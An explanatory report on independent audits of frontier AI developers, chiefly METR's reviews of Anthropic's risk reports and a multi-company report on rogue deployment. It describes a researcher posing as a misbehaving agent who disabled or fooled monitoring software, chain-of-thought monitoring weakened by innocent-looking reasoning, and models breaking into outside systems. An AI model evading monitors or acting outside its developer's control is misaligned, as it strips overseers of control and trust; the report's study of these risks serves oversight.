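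| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, adding tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Nobody has a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown break in well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. Most evaluators then had no more access than an ordinary customer, and those with more worked under confidential contracts. Reviews were one-off, and few looked at how a company made decisions. Brundage and colleagues count METR's first review of Anthropic among the earliest AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, though the paper doesn't attribute every judgment to every author.

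They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require heavy investment, but could possibly follow in early 2027 and late 2027. To reach AAL-3, an auditor must be able to account for a company's computing power well enough to rule out a large hidden training run. At AAL-4, that account must be reliable even if the company tries to falsify it. Monitoring devices on chips and proofs of training could eventually make this possible, but they are still small experiments or designs. Engineers have also built protected environments in which an auditor and a company can run a test without seeing each other's secrets, but have tried them only on small systems that no customer uses.

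In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced flaws in widely used cryptographic methods, which makes the assumption about cryptography at AAL-4 look less safe. An auditor could use newer methods that the flaws don't affect, but even AAL-4, the top level, would still depend on an unproved assumption.

### Three reviews of Anthropic's own arguments

In summer 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how a small team checked it. From 20 August the team read the unredacted draft, sample data from Anthropic's tests and a critique by its stress-testing staff.

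METR also listed the assumptions its judgment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. For example, monitoring a model's chain of thought works poorly if training has taught the model to make its reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model to do this. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The mistake seems to have been honest, but METR would have repeated it if it had accepted the first answer.

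METR wanted to test the other answers by questioning employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency, but one interview is little evidence about a whole company. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power went into Opus 4.

Anthropic read the review before publication under a non-disclosure agreement and made no changes. METR agreed that the risk was very low and thought the evidence as a whole supported this.

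METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, is more critical than the previous review. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, thought the removals justified on the whole, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the company's tests. Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour, and the company's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its employees.

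The private correspondence also revealed weaknesses that the public couldn't have seen. A scan for harmful incentives in Anthropic's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them, although staff then checked those by hand. One set of experiments had methodological problems, which made METR think undetected faults in the others were slightly more likely.

METR (2026) said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Six months later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of the same model had broken into an outside organisation's systems in January. This happened during a test without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't contradict METR's remark about public use. But METR didn't know of it in March, and apparently neither did Anthropic.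 In October 2025, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that claims of having found none would be more convincing.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument again relied on a staff survey. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field.

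### Four companies in one report

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a developer operate outside that developer's control.

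The companies let METR test internal models, read those models' chains of thought and see non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. METR asked what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would get the chance. Each company received a private report and then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish. METR says the companies had no editorial control, in an account reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. It adds that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies held back nothing else important to its conclusions.

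For one part of the project, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. AI agents do much of their planning in text that monitors can read, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade monitoring in this way. This conclusion holds only while models write their plans intelligibly, and Mythos 5's reasoning was already harder to follow.

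A joint report makes it easier to compare companies and notice problems they share. But only four developers took part, all voluntarily. The companies that most need a review may be the least likely to volunteer, while those that do volunteer take on the burden of being reviewed.

### The reviews of October and November 2026

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers changed only minor points of wording and method after hearing Anthropic's comments.

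The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its July models low, but mainly because those models had limited abilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

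Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such a critical review appear. But a veto makes published reviews harder to interpret even when the company doesn't use it, because readers don't know how many other reviews a company has blocked or how much reviewers softened their wording in advance.

The two reports of 5 November came from a longer visit. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased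 models.

One METR report estimates how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's work. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. In the main analysis, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices of method gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and how fast individual employees work isn't the same as the company's rate of progress.

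The other is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement wasn't clearly false, but it hid how close to a doubling the company thought it was, and only someone who could read both versions could have noticed this.

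Readers can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

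Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, and not only a commercial one, since publishing methods for accelerating AI research could add to the risk METR was studying. But it doesn't justify limiting the evidence to a single reviewer, because a second evaluator or a public body could examine the same material in confidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR.

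In all its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR largely agreed with the company that the risk was low, but its reasons became less reassuring. In October 2025 it thought Anthropic's evidence supported the conclusion. In later reviews it relied more on the model's clean public record, its own tests and the limits of the models' abilities. The reviews cover different risks, so they don't show a steady decline in Anthropic's work. But limited ability will stop being a reason to consider the risk low once models improve enough, and if METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress is right, that point is approaching faster than before.

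### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026) adds that the team has six members and can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They also get company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. A company without a veto can still control much of what the public learns. In November, Anthropic let METR state its conclusions but not most of the evidence.

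Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, meaning they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

Embedded evaluators can find out which documents exist before asking for them and hear about problems that nobody has written down. They may also come to see things as their hosts do, much as METR's AI reviewers did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Rotating the team or having outsiders review its conclusions would reduce this risk.

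OpenAI has mostly given METR access for specific projects. It responded to a similar list of assumptions when METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, and METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release that November. OpenAI also took part in the four-company report and allowed the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Under the White House accord, it is due to hire an auditor by the end of December 2026.

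Brundage and colleagues placed only the first of the arrangements below on their scale. The other placements apply their criteria.

| Arrangement | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | AAL-1 | About ten weeks, relying mainly on company documents, written answers and one interview |
| Reviews of March and May 2026 | AAL-1 at most | Documents and answers about one model or one argument |
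| Four-company report, May 2026 | AAL-1, with parts of AAL-2 | Tests of internal models and a practical test of one company's monitors, but a window of only one month |
| Review of October 2026 | Below AAL-1 | The reviewers worked only from the company's report |
| Reports of 5 November 2026 | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal records, but no access to the models and a narrow question |
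| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Potentially AAL-2 | Broad access over a longer period, if the team uses it to check the company's claims directly |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face investigation | AAL-1 | Many internal transcripts, but six days on site and questions that OpenAI set |

None of these arrangements comes close to AAL-3. An evaluator with an employee's access would miss a project that executives hide from most employees. METR's reviews therefore make honest mistakes less likely to persist, but they can't rule out deliberate deception.

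### Whether reviews change what companies do

Some reviews have clearly led companies to correct themselves. Anthropic changed its account of how it had trained Opus 4 after questions from METR. METR raised six significant issues in a draft of the pilot review but only three in the final version, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. Anthropic also discovered the January break-in while preparing transcripts for METR. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by Britain's AISI and its American counterpart that revealed safety problems, which developers fixed before release.

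Most of METR's known effects are on what Anthropic wrote, which is easier to change than how a company trains or deploys its models. For example, Anthropic began its large search of its records nine months after METR's advice about incidents, and OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted the search. Published examples also favour success, because a company has more reason to mention the problems it fixed than the advice it ignored.

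A public log of recommendations would be a better guide. For each one, a reviewer could record the date, the company's answer and whether a later reviewer confirmed the change. The log still wouldn't show how many changes the company would have made anyway, but it would reveal which recommendations are repeated year after year.

### Payment, ties, staffing and access

Donations fund METR, which accepts no payment from the companies it reviews. METR (2026) reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, although METR has other projects too. But an evaluator can depend on a company without receiving money from it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that developers give METR access and free use of their models, which METR uses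 for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The free use in the Hugging Face investigation alone was worth about $400,000, as much as some AAL-1 audits cost.

Personal ties are harder to measure. The field is small, and people move between developers, evaluators and the bodies that write the standards. METR's blunt criticism of Anthropic is good evidence that friendly relations haven't silenced it. But a reviewer who thinks like the company may miss a question that a stranger would ask, and nobody can find that omission by reading the review. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties and requiring a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor. Long waiting periods would shrink an already small supply of experts, so they are easier to justify for the people who lead an audit than for everyone who contributes to it.

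Two and a half people also can't examine much of a large company in eleven weeks. They can choose where to look, which is valuable if the company can't predict the choice. AI can read more than they can, but it may miss the same things as the models under review. Training more auditors takes time. An accreditation scheme, which Brundage and colleagues propose, could help buyers and regulators tell competent newcomers from firms that only complete checklists.

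The most serious weakness is that the company can withdraw access. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, and METR has acknowledged that concern about future invitations influenced some of its choices in the OpenAI investigation. Standard terms would help by preventing companies from seeking out the most accommodating reviewer. Brundage and colleagues also suggest borrowing a rule from accounting, under which an auditor draws an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. A legal duty to be audited, such as the one that begins in Illinois in 2028, would also make refusal riskier.

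Government inspectors would depend less on invitations from companies, but Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and because they don't want one institution to hold all oversight power. AISI, whose testers caught Mythos 5's misconduct, weakens the first argument. The second is stronger, since the American government is also a customer of these companies and, in the Pentagon dispute, an opponent of one of them. Using both private auditors and public inspectors, who can check each other's work, would be safer than relying on either alone.

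### What financial auditing got right and wrong

METR's readers can't see all its evidence, which isn't unusual in itself, since investors have long relied on auditors to examine confidential company records for them. But there are no agreed rules for deciding that the risk from a model is "low", whereas financial auditors share rules about what counts as income or debt, so two of them should reach similar figures from the same records.

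Brundage and colleagues blame the scandals at Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, on auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so any audit firm that relied on their fees would have the same problem. Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion of its reported cash turned out not to exist. An auditor at AAL-1 could not rule out a similar deception by an AI developer, because auditors at that level take the company's statements largely at face value.

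Brundage and colleagues urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and at AAL-3 they require the money to come from someone else. A public body could choose each company's auditor and pay it from a common fund financed by a levy on developers. New York's RAISE Act already makes large developers share the cost of the state's AI office, which is a precedent for collecting such a levy.

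They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If it could also read unredacted reports, it could check whether the evidence behind a review like METR's supports the conclusion. Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR published its November reports. American law requires a listed company to have its accounts audited by a firm overseen by the accounting board, but no federal board oversees the auditors of its safety claims.

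Even good supervision does not eliminate what accountants call the "expectations gap". Many people believe an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise less than that. Anyone who reads only that METR agreed with Anthropic could make the same mistake, which is why Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state its level and the assumptions behind it.

The benefits agency would need a different audit, because METR's reviews concern catastrophes, not errors in appeals. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI. At AAL-2, the auditor confirms that the model it examined is the one in service. An audit at that level might cost $1 million or more, a lot for one agency to spend on checking a single tool. Several agencies that buy the same model could share one audit of the developer and spend their own money on checking the drafts.
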